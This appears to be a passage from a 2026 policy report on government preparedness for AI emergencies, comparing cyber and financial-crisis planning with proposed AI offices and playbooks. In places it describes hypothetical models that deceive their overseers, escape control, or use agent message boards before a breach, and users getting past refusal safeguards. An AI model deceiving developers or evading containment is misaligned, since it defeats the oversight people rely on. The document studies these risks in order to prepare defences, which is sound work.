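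### Efforts to add AI to cyber plans

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about flaws in AI systems and attacks on them. CISA prepared for the playbook with tabletop exercises, the first of which lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

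The playbook defines an incident as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the data they hold. Raunak and Cihon (2026) call this "AI under attack" in *AI Incident Management*. The definition covers hackers who steal a model or corrupt its training data, but it does not directly cover any of the three cases above, in which the AI system itself is the danger. Nelson (2026) writes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the definition also excludes AI that helps an attacker deceive people.

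In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further and told agencies to build responses to AI failures into their existing incident plans. NIST was to work with industry on standards and on equipment for response teams. The plan also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks, so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their chief AI officers and CAISI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" that left open who had the authority to carry it out. The paper recommended bringing AI companies into the revision of CISA's playbooks and holding regular joint exercises.

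NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, almost ten months after the Action Plan. Raunak and Cihon proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from AI misuse or malfunction. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop. It still listed an update to NIST's main incident-response guide as future work.

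The October guidance on control incidents is the most practical result so far. Its ten voluntary practices include running drills, building ways to shut agents down quickly, checking that containment works before restarting, and notifying the government. That advice could have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. But the guidance is mainly for developers, and a government also needs to know which of its agencies will take charge when a developer reports an incident.

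### An annex or a separate plan?

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors think cyber plans are the wrong place to start. Australia intends to manage AI incidents within its general crisis framework, where the closest category is a cyber incident. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, they point out that a model can help someone make a biological weapon without any breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

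If officials treated that as a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister would lead the response and the government would follow a plan for compromised computer systems. Grundy and Sadler would prefer the government to involve AI developers, data-centre operators and AI safety experts, and to prepare measures in advance, such as restricting access to the model or returning to an earlier version. They propose a dedicated AI crisis plan, which a later section covers.

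The American system has the same weakness. None of its lines of effort includes testing an AI model, and PPD-41 gives no role to CAISI, which did not exist when the directive was issued in 2016.

The alternative is to add an annex on AI to the existing cyber plan. The best argument for this is that agencies used PPD-41 during SolarWinds and learned whom to call and where information got stuck, whereas nobody has used a new AI plan in a crisis. With a separate plan, officials could also end up arguing over which one applies when an AI agent attacks a power company, just when they need to act quickly.

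Sean McGregor, who works on recording AI incidents, gave a narrower answer at the NIST workshop. If a company's hosted model helps with a request it is supposed to refuse, McGregor counts that as a security incident. On this view, Grundy and Sadler's weapons example could fit a cyber plan, because the user got past a safeguard. The argument doesn't work for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer with its safeguards removed, because the user has not broken into anything.

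The existing plan is also less well tested than it was. SolarWinds was six years ago, and the revision is unfinished. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" in October. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that President Trump's task force does not include CISA, and that experts fear the group will struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* (Digital Watch) describes how one federal agency's outdated and untested plan delayed help from outside specialists after hackers broke in.

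An AI annex could reuse the cyber plan's contacts, meeting arrangements and secure communications, much as Britain reused its draft flu bill for Covid-19. It would need its own rule for when to activate it.

An annex is probably the better choice if it has its own trigger, such as two independent tests that confirm a dangerous skill. It should also make CAISI the lead for assessing the model, alongside the FBI and CISA, and let officials warn hospitals without waiting for the developer to agree. An annex without that trigger would not be used until somebody had been hacked. If the new skill were designing pathogens, the health department would need to lead, so the pandemic plan would need the same trigger.

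## What does financial crisis planning teach?

In spring 2008, US Treasury staff had a list of steps they might take if the banking system started to collapse, but the department had neither the money nor the legal authority to take any of them. Pandemic and cyber plans, by contrast, mostly cover how agencies should use powers they already have.

### The Break the Glass memo

Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, collapsed over the weekend of 14 March 2008, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, financed its sale to JPMorgan. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what to do if something worse happened. Swagel (2009) recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that it went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in April. The memo was called "Break the Glass",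 after the glass over a fire alarm (McCormick, 2023, *Break the Glass*).

Banks held mortgages and mortgage-backed securities that were losing value as borrowers defaulted. The losses reduced the banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The memo offered four options:

- buy the bad assets from the banks;
- insure the assets against further losses;
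- buy stakes in the banks, which would give them new capital directly;
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default.

Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund, at a time when outside economists expected US institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described the memo as ten pages of ideas with no details.

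Every option needed a vote in Congress, and Swagel saw no chance of getting one while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the later rescue, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials also feared asking for emergency powers because a refusal might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. Paulson could ask only once the system was close to failing. A government that wants AI emergency powers in advance would meet the same lack of interest, but it has less to fear from losing the vote, because that wouldn't make any model more dangerous.

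### From Bear Stearns to the first payments

The table counts days from 14 March 2008. Its dates come from Swagel, Jester and colleagues, GAO, and the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13 March | Bear Stearns reports that its liquid assets have fallen by $15 billion, or 88 per cent |
| 0 | 14 March | The weekend of Bear Stearns's collapse begins |
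| 18 to 47 | April | Paulson shows Bernanke the memo |
| 121 | 13 July | Paulson asks for power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies |
| 138 | 30 July | Congress grants it |
| 177 | 7 September | The government takes control of both companies |
| 185 | 15 September | The investment bank Lehman Brothers fails |
| 186 | 16 September | The Fed rescues the insurer AIG |
| 188 | 18 September | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for a rescue fund |
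| 199 | 29 September | The House rejects the bill, 228 to 205 |
| 203 | 3 October | The House passes an amended bill, 263 to 171 |
| 213 | 13 October | Nine large banks agree to take government capital |
| 228 | 28 October | The Treasury pays $115 billion to eight of them |

The memo saved time at the start. Paulson's staff already knew the main options when they worked through the night of 17 September, and the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill on 20 September, five days after Lehman failed.

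Preparation could not make Congress move faster. The House changed its mind only after share prices fell almost 9 per cent in a day, wiping out more than $1 trillion. A leap in AI hacking skill might give lawmakers no comparable signal until attackers had used it. The Treasury's bill also barred courts and agencies from reviewing the secretary's decisions, which provoked so much anger that the final law added several layers of oversight. Anyone drafting an AI emergency law would do better to include court review from the start.

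### How far the rescue followed the plan

The new law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with $700 billion instead of the memo's $500 billion. Paulson meant to spend it on the memo's first option, buying bad assets. He disliked government ownership of banks, and Swagel thought Congress would never have approved it.

Within days of the vote, the Treasury switched to buying stakes in banks instead of bad assets. Buying the assets would have meant pricing more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, and officials expected to hold only small test auctions by December. Stakes were much simpler, since one standard contract could cover every bank. Jester and colleagues also estimated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on bad assets buys only a dollar of assets.

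The switch was legal because Congress had let the secretary, after consulting the Fed chair, buy any financial instrument if this was necessary for financial stability. The Congressional Research Service's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)* says the law's definitions gave the secretary wide leeway. Officials then wrote most of the contract terms in four days, from 9 to 13 October. No law let them force a bank to take the money, so they made it cheap, with a 5 per cent dividend that rose to 9 per cent after five years.

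The rescue therefore used an idea from the memo, but not the one Paulson preferred. The memo's main weakness was that it did not work out how long each option would take to start. AI planners can easily repeat this mistake. They might list "help hospitals repair their software" as a step, but officials won't know whether it takes a week or a year until they have tried it with a few hospitals.

Broad authority let the Treasury correct its plan, but the change did political damage. The new programme was not the one lawmakers had voted for, and the Treasury explained the change badly. By November, officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money.

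The bank programmes eventually returned $275 billion on about $250 billion committed, according to Jester and colleagues, who were defending their own work. The first payments did not end the crisis, and Citigroup needed another $20 billion in November.

### Emergency lending

The Fed could rescue AIG one day after Lehman failed because it did not have to ask Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

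The New York Fed also had emergency paperwork ready. Its *Doomsday Book* (2006) contains long and short loan agreements, draft resolutions for the people who must approve a loan, and court papers. The bank's lawyers kept it on paper and on CD-ROM in case they lost power or their network. It includes arrangements for the San Francisco Fed to take over some lending if New York could not operate, and a rule that lets fewer than five members of the Fed's board approve a loan if the others are unavailable and the vote is unanimous. Its editor warned that many of the legal memos were out of date.

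In the case of Lehman Brothers, a good written plan could not settle a question that officials had left open. Before the bank's last weekend, the New York Fed planned to gather rival banks, with a lawyer present to protect them under competition law, and give them until Asian markets opened to agree on a rescue. But the section of the plan on the Fed's own financial commitment still needed an overhaul. The banks found no solution, and Lehman went bankrupt on Monday.

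The closest AI counterpart to a section 13(3) loan is the is-informed letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic. Such a letter is just as fast, but it can only restrict a product, not fund repairs to a hospital's computers. In 2021 Congress created a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, with $100 million over five years, which the homeland security secretary can use when a significant cyber incident has happened or is imminent. The fund is a useful start, but it is much smaller than the money available for banks.

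An AI version of the Doomsday Book would cost very little and need no new law. It could hold draft letters to developers, contracts with outside testers, warnings for hospitals, and legal advice on how rival developers can share information in an emergency.

Even with more money, AI officials would lack one of the Fed's advantages. Fear drives bank runs, so a believable promise can stop one, but no government promise can make flawed software safe. On 19 September 2008 the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, which many people used like savings accounts. The guarantee covered more than $3.4 trillion, and no further fund had failed by the time Swagel wrote.

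### Stress tests

In February 2009, the Treasury Department announced a stress test to find out how much capital banks would need to keep lending through a severe downturn. According to Mondaq's *The Financial Stability Plan*, the test was mandatory for 19 banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $80 billion of capital. If an imagined recession would cause it to lose $50 billion, it would have $30 billion of capital left, or 3 per cent of those assets. If the minimum is 4 per cent, the bank must raise $10 billion now. In the 2009 test, ten of the 19 banks needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Officials could publish the results without causing a panic because the government had promised to supply any capital that private investors did not.

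UK AISI's simulated networks mainly test how well a model attacks. A closer AI counterpart would test the defenders. Officials could ask whether a hospital would keep running if attackers had a model as good as the one developers expect in six months, and then require repairs by a fixed date. They would need money for hospitals that failed the test and an agreed measure of distress, equivalent to the 4 per cent, but neither exists for AI. METR's time horizon tracks what models can do, which is only part of the danger.

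An agreed measure can also be wrong. In July 2008 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said both had adequate capital. Weeks later, a Morgan Stanley team examined their books for the Treasury and found them deeply insolvent. Jester and colleagues note that several banks failed or nearly failed while regulators still classed them as well capitalised.

### Plans for a company's own failure

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large US banks have had to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without endangering the financial system. Regulators also told five of the biggest to write recovery plans for avoiding failure, for example by selling parts of the business. According to Banker & Tradesman's *U.S. Banks Told to Make Plans for Preventing Collapse*, the banks had to be able to carry out the recovery plans within three to six months, with "no assumption of extraordinary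 support from the public sector".

The shutdown procedures that California's governor wants from AI companies are a partial counterpart to banks' living wills. They cover switching off a model, but not the failure of the company that runs it. If a developer went bankrupt, the model's weights might be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. A living will for a developer could specify who may buy the weights, who will pay the security staff until the sale, and how long hospitals and other essential customers can keep using the model.

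Banks write their own living wills and have little reason to admit that they could not fail safely. Fortune (2016) reported that Kashkari, by then head of the Minneapolis Fed, thought living wills were not enough and called for "bolder, transformational options".

### The Silicon Valley Bank weekend

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, failed on Friday 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Most of its deposits were above the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insurance limit of $250,000, so many start-ups did not know whether they could pay their staff the next week.

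The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which can leave large depositors with losses. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor describes an exception for failures that threaten the whole banking system. The Treasury secretary, the FDIC's board and the Fed's board must all agree to use it, after consulting the president. They agreed to use it for Silicon Valley Bank on a Sunday, and the joint statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement on Actions Relating to Silicon* (2023) promised depositors access to all their money on Monday morning.

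The Fed also opened a new lending programme for other banks that Sunday. The Treasury supported it with up to $25 billion from an existing fund, and the FDIC would recover its losses through a special charge on banks, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (2023).

Officials took two days to protect a failed bank's depositors in 2023, whereas the first capital payments in 2008 came 43 days after Lehman failed. This comparison overstates the improvement, since protecting one bank's depositors is easier than buying stakes in many banks. The 2008 guarantee for money market funds is a closer match, and it took four days. Even so, officials in 2023 had the powers, the money and a clear list of who had to agree.

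The warning system did much worse. A Federal Reserve review (2023) found that supervisors did not fully understand the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little to make it fix the problems they found. Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post-Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* lists the bank's reliance on uninsured deposits and its poor handling of interest-rate risk among the causes. The bank had grown so quickly that it had not yet taken a Fed stress test. The test might not have helped, because its main scenario in 2022 assumed low interest rates, and the bank lost money when rates rose.

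The Fed's review also blamed the 2018 loosening of rules for medium-sized banks. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* instead blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate rises. Either way, supervisors could see the bank's accounts and had the power to demand changes.

METR's evaluators inside Anthropic have less power than those supervisors, because they can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic to fix a problem. A government that relied on such evaluators would need a rule for problems that remain unfixed. For example, any serious finding still unresolved after 30 days could go to a named official with the authority to act on it.

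No US agency could do for AI what the FDIC did that weekend. The Commerce Department can restrict a model's export, CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies, and the Treasury's clearinghouse can only advise. None can take over a failing developer, stop the dangerous part of its work and keep the rest running for the people who depend on it.

### Does the promise of rescue encourage risk?

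People may take more risks when they expect someone else to cover their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Treasury officials worried about it when they helped save Bear Stearns. They hoped its shareholders had lost enough to make others careful, but the bank's lenders lost nothing. When Lehman failed six months later, many foreign investors were unprepared. The earlier rescue may be one reason, though Swagel thought these investors had misunderstood American policy.

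There is also some direct evidence from the economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, who found in 2014 that banks rescued through TARP went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. The banks mostly took these risks within the same regulatory categories, so their capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose. In a 2016 speech at Brookings, Kashkari said the biggest banks were "still too big to fail".

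Refusing to rescue a failing firm can do more harm than rescuing it. Lehman's failure set off a run on money market funds, which lost about $200 billion between 5 and 19 September, and ordinary companies told the Treasury that they could not borrow. Swagel and his colleagues disliked rescuing Bear Stearns but saw little alternative, because the bank had collapsed too fast for anyone to prepare.

An AI developer might take more risks if it expected the government to protect hospitals from whatever it released. In an invented example, a company would gain $200 million by releasing a model two months early, before defenders are ready. The early release would create a 5 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage, or $500 million on average. Government preparation would halve the damage. The company would release early if it expected to pay less than $200 million for the damage.

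| Share of the damage the company pays | Without government preparation | With government preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Expects to pay $50 million; releases early | Expects to pay $25 million; releases early |
| 50 per cent | Expects to pay $250 million; waits | Expects to pay $125 million; releases early |
| 100 per cent | Expects to pay $500 million; waits | Expects to pay $250 million; waits |

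In the middle row, preparation creates moral hazard, because the company takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided. The top row is probably closer to reality, since victims would find it hard to trace an attack to one model and win damages. In that row, the company releases early whether or not the government prepares, so preparation is clearly worthwhile.

A different version of moral hazard could arise if a government depended on one company's models for its defence. Officials might then hesitate to shut down a dangerous model or let the company fail, and the company, knowing this, might take more risks.

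A government could make large AI developers pay for emergency repairs after an attack that used their models, much as the FDIC imposed a special charge on banks in 2023. A flat charge would recover money but would not encourage caution, because careful and careless companies would pay the same. The FDIC partly avoided this problem by basing its charge on banks' uninsured deposits, the kind that customers had rushed to withdraw from Silicon Valley Bank. For AI, the charge could depend on how much time a developer gave defenders to prepare before releasing a model with a dangerous new skill.

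## Which offices and playbooks have been proposed?

Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and lawmakers have proposed plans for the first days of an AI emergency and offices that could take charge, as the FDIC does when a bank fails. They largely agree on what officials should do, but not on who should do it or whether companies should have to cooperate.

### Three invented emergencies

Wasil and colleagues set out an early, detailed version of the idea in 2024. They described plausible emergencies and asked whether the US government would notice each one and how it could respond. They did not try to estimate how likely each emergency was.

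In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its AI research. The previous model had made this research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it about ten times as fast. Tests suggest the model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Within days or months the model far surpasses the best human scientists, and too few people understand its experiments to keep it under control. Some employees were worried from the start but did not know whom in government to tell.

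This scenario looked less far-fetched by late 2026. METR reported a twofold speed-up in AI progress, close to what the scenario's fictional company had reached one model before its emergency.

In the second scenario, a more cautious developer with a similar model pauses work until its safeguards are ready. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, trusting safeguards that some of its scientists doubt. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them.

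For the first emergency, Wasil and colleagues recommend halting the model's development, securing its weights, and convening AI and national security experts within the first 48 hours. They propose much less for cases where somebody has already stolen or published the weights. A plan for those two emergencies therefore consists mostly of better security at AI companies and rules on which models they may publish.

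### Where a warning could get lost

A government has to detect a threat, pass the warning to someone with authority, and respond. Wasil and colleagues found gaps at each stage.

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of safety tests. But a company that noticed a dangerous skill during ordinary development, outside a formal test, had no duty to report it. This gap has widened since President Trump revoked the order.

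Their main remedy was for officials to interview researchers at the three to five leading developers regularly, perhaps monthly. The officials would ask which of a model's abilities were most impressive or worrying, how much AI was speeding up research, and how seriously the company took safety. Inspectors in nuclear power and aviation already interview staff in this way.

Interviews could reveal concerns that never appear in a test report. For example, an interviewer in June 2026 might have learned about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using before the Hugging Face breach, but only by asking the right question. Employees may also say little if their managers choose who attends.

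Wasil and colleagues therefore also recommended government auditors inside companies, modelled on the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. They wanted a hotline too, staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

Government officials could fail to act on even a clear warning. A junior official might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. This is probably the easiest gap to close. Wasil and colleagues suggested flowcharts, contact details for companies and computing providers, and briefings for the officials who would receive the call.

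The response stage is harder to fix. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Researchers also did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, a problem that the taxonomy described earlier is meant to avoid.

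Ordinary cyber defences, such as firewalls and malware detection, may not be enough to contain a model. Containment could also fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and train staff in escalation procedures. Under their proposal, governments would track computing resources and consider making incident reports mandatory.

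### Who would be in charge?

Wasil and colleagues proposed a dedicated AI emergency preparedness office. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, write emergency plans, coordinate agencies, and alert the president and national security advisers in a crisis. They modeled it on the White House's pandemic preparedness office, with a similar mix of technical, security and emergency-planning staff.

The proposal does not specify where the office would sit, how many people it would need or what it would cost. It also assumes that the government could halt a model's development within 48 hours, although no US law clearly allows this. The proposal describes the office's job well, but a president would have to make most of the difficult decisions before setting up the office.

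CNAS would rely more on existing bodies. Its 2025 plan would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and add a working group led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. The group would report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants the science office to plan now for mandatory testing and information-sharing, in case voluntary cooperation fails. Such a plan would have been useful in June 2026, when officials had few options between asking Anthropic for help and sending it an export order.

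The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, also wants a stronger CAISI, but mainly to help the United States win the AI race. The institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time staff and recommends a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. Companies could voluntarily give CAISI confidential reports on where AI is heading.

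The institute's most useful idea for an emergency is a reserve of private-sector experts who could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs. That is long enough for a reservist to stay through a response lasting several weeks. The institute suggests a $100 million pilot at the Defense Department.

The reserve would build on the US Tech Force. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the Tech Force in its first month. By June 2026, about six months after its launch, it had taken on ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

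The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would receive incident reports, license private auditors and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders. These details come from the July text, which has since been revised.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Under California's law, a theft of weights counts only if death or injury follows. A dangerous skill found in a test would not be an incident under the bill, but it might appear in the confidential risk reports that the under secretary would also receive.

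The new office would have large duties and few resources. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the position in a single line and provides no funding or special hiring powers. An earlier draft from June gave similar duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay experts above the usual federal scale. Under the July bill, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules and would still be hiring staff during that time.

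Writing in Open Forum, Grundy and Sadler propose that Australia make AI emergencies a separate category in its national crisis framework, with their own plan, which would not require a new agency. Officials would decide in advance who could authorise each measure and work out what else would stop working if a model went offline. Most of the important companies are abroad, so the plan would need direct contacts in other countries, especially the United States.

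Grundy and Sadler say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

The table compares the proposals. A dash means that a proposal's main recommendations do not cover the point.

| Proposal | Host agency | Legal basis | Staff and budget | Trigger | Power to compel information | Exercises |
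|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | New office, location open | – | Mixed expertise; no numbers | "Red lines" for each scenario | Auditors inside companies; no law drafted | Regular drills |
| Somani and colleagues | – | – | – | Shared criteria for detecting loss of control | Governments should consider mandatory reports | Training at developers |
| CNAS | CAISI, with a White House working group | Mostly existing powers; new whistleblower law | More money for CAISI | Plans for specific scenarios | Voluntary at first, with a mandatory plan in reserve | Regular, with companies and nonprofits |
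| America First Policy Institute | CAISI | New law | $50–100 million a year | – | None; reports are voluntary | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New under secretary at Commerce | New law | No funding provided | Imminent catastrophic risk, for emergency orders | Yes | – |
| Australian crisis plan | Existing crisis system | Existing framework; review of infrastructure law | – | AI-related threat to public safety or national security | Possibly, through infrastructure law | National exercise programme |

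Of the two American proposals that would put an office into law, the America First plan, a June draft, provides funding but relies on voluntary reports, while the FRONTIER Act, a July bill, requires companies to report but gives the office no budget. An office with both funding and mandatory reporting would be stronger than either proposal's. It would still need to run exercises, which neither proposal includes among the office's main tasks.

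### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements now and keeping them ready for a crisis, because an AI emergency may cross borders before governments have agreed on a response. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 treaty change to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before countries were ready to adopt it, so they could act fairly quickly once the politics changed.

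Countries must agree in advance on the scope, main duties and wording of such a draft. It should consist of separate parts, so that countries can use only those that suit the crisis. Existing institutions should be able to enforce it, because there will be no time to build new ones. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a market shock caused by AI.

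This would be harder for AI than the HFC example suggests. The Kigali Amendment added well-understood chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that already had members, meetings and compliance rules. AI has no such treaty, and officials cannot specify in advance which dangerous capability will emerge next. An agreement on whom to call, what to tell them and how to share test results would be more realistic than a draft ban. Chatham House also suggests rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, which could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes.

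### Radical optionality

Governments may want to prepare before they decide whether to regulate AI at all. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, call on governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to impose good ones later.

Their argument starts from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
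- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

If all four are right, waiting for clear evidence leaves a government unprepared, while detailed rules written today may address the wrong problem. The sensible course is to invest in measures that would be useful either way. Winter and Bullock favour company reporting to the government, protection for whistleblowers, better testing, and rules that take effect only when a set condition is met. They think reporting would be a small burden. A rule the Biden administration proposed would have had about five companies each send an email every few months.

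They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required another bill.

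The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's argument is that governments should be willing to spend almost any amount on this preparation, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. This is a poor guide to budgeting because it would justify nearly every proposal and cannot rank them. A much more modest argument is enough to justify preparation, since an office that costs $100 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point.

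Knowing when to stop preparing and act is a harder problem. A government can put off choosing a permanent policy, but an emergency may force it to decide within days whether to restrict a model. Having more options does not ensure that ministers choose one in time, as Britain found in February 2020. The approach therefore works best with fixed conditions that force a decision, like the 48-hour rule suggested earlier.

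### A sample playbook for the first 72 hours

The playbook below combines steps that each appear in some form in at least two of the proposals. No government has adopted it. The hours are illustrative, except for the 48-hour limit for restricting the model, which follows Wasil and colleagues. The clock starts when a developer or employee reports that a model has a dangerous new skill or has escaped control.

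| Hours | Step | Who acts | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Take the report through a known channel and pass it to senior officials | Trained duty officer | Wasil and colleagues; Somani and colleagues |
| 2–6 | Bring the developer, AI experts and responsible agencies together | Crisis coordinator | Wasil and colleagues; Open Forum |
| 2–12 | Secure the model's weights | Developer, with security agencies | Wasil and colleagues; Somani and colleagues |
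| 6–48 | Have government experts assess the danger | National testing body | CNAS; Chatham House |
| 6–48 | If needed, pause the model or limit access to it | Official with legal authority, and the developer | Wasil and colleagues; Open Forum |
| 12–48 | Tell allies what is known | Diplomats and testing body | Wasil and colleagues; CNAS |
| 48–72 | Collect the evidence and decisions for a later review | Crisis coordinator | CNAS; Chatham House |

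Whether the assessment or the pause should come first depends on the emergency. If a model is already acting outside its developer's control, the developer should stop it before anyone studies it. If testers have found a new skill in a model that is still securely stored, officials have time to repeat the test first.

To work, this plan would also need steps for warning hospitals, informing the public and lifting the restrictions afterwards. It omits Grundy and Sadler's check on which services depend on the model. That check should come before any shutdown that can wait a few hours. In the United States, the pause would probably begin as a request to the developer.

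### Plans that only reassure

A plan can make officials feel prepared without improving their response. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in a 1999 book about disasters like large oil spills. Organisations had written confident plans for these disasters but could not carry them out. Exercise Cygnus showed a similar fault in Britain's plans before Covid-19.

The sample playbook could easily become another fantasy document. The step "Have government experts assess the danger" requires a finished test, cleared staff and access to the model, and an exercise would show whether these exist. Officials could phone a developer without warning on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can pause a model. They should then publish the delay, even if they withhold the details, fix whatever went wrong and repeat the call.

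### One more agency without power

A new office might also attend the meeting without being able to change its outcome, as seems to have happened to CAISI over Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act's July text does not mention CAISI, so a second Commerce Department office could compete with it for the same few experts.

Expanding CAISI would be faster than creating a separate office, provided that Congress gave it secure funding and the right to see unreleased models. Its director would also need direct access to the president's national security staff. A separate office makes more sense for coordination, since CAISI cannot tell the FBI or the health department what to do. That office could be small, as long as other agencies had to respond to its requests.

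### Capture by the companies

Any such office would need information and staff from the companies it monitored, and it might come to see problems as they do. Companies also help to write the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders. A company's proposal may still be good, but lawmakers should check what burdens it would place on that company and its rivals.

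The America First plan carries the clearest risk of a conflict of interest, because it would make CAISI a "front door" for companies seeking the government's help, for example with deregulation, while also asking it to test their models for national security risks. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had a similar combination of roles, promoting the nuclear power industry and regulating it. Reservists who kept their jobs at AI companies would bring the same conflicts of interest as company staff on loan.

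The FRONTIER Act would require private auditors to follow rules on funding and conflicts of interest, and would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies. It would not require the same yearly check on the under secretary.

### Could readiness speed up a race?

Preparing for powerful AI might encourage governments to build it sooner. The America First plan would direct the construction or conversion of secure data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips, perhaps within 18 months. These would help the government test models on classified data and build stronger military AI. A rival state could not easily tell which purpose they served and might speed up its own programme.

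Wasil and colleagues thought the United States might respond to their first scenario by nationalising AI development. They warned that a race with China could then leave scientists too little time to make AI safe. They preferred a verifiable agreement with China, if it was willing.

Much of the preparation described here would do little to speed up a race, because hotlines, exercises and better security for model weights do not make AI more capable. Better security for the weights makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them. CNAS also recommends discussing incident response with adversaries, which could reduce the risk that one government mistakes another's AI accident for an attack.

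### What has been adopted

No government had adopted any of these proposals in full by early December 2026. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the next section covers, is the closest the United States has come to a central office for AI emergencies.

Wasil and colleagues wanted embedded auditors who report to the government. Companies have adopted part of this idea, as evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI but do not report to the government. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is in line with the RAND and CNAS proposals on drills and containment, but it is voluntary.

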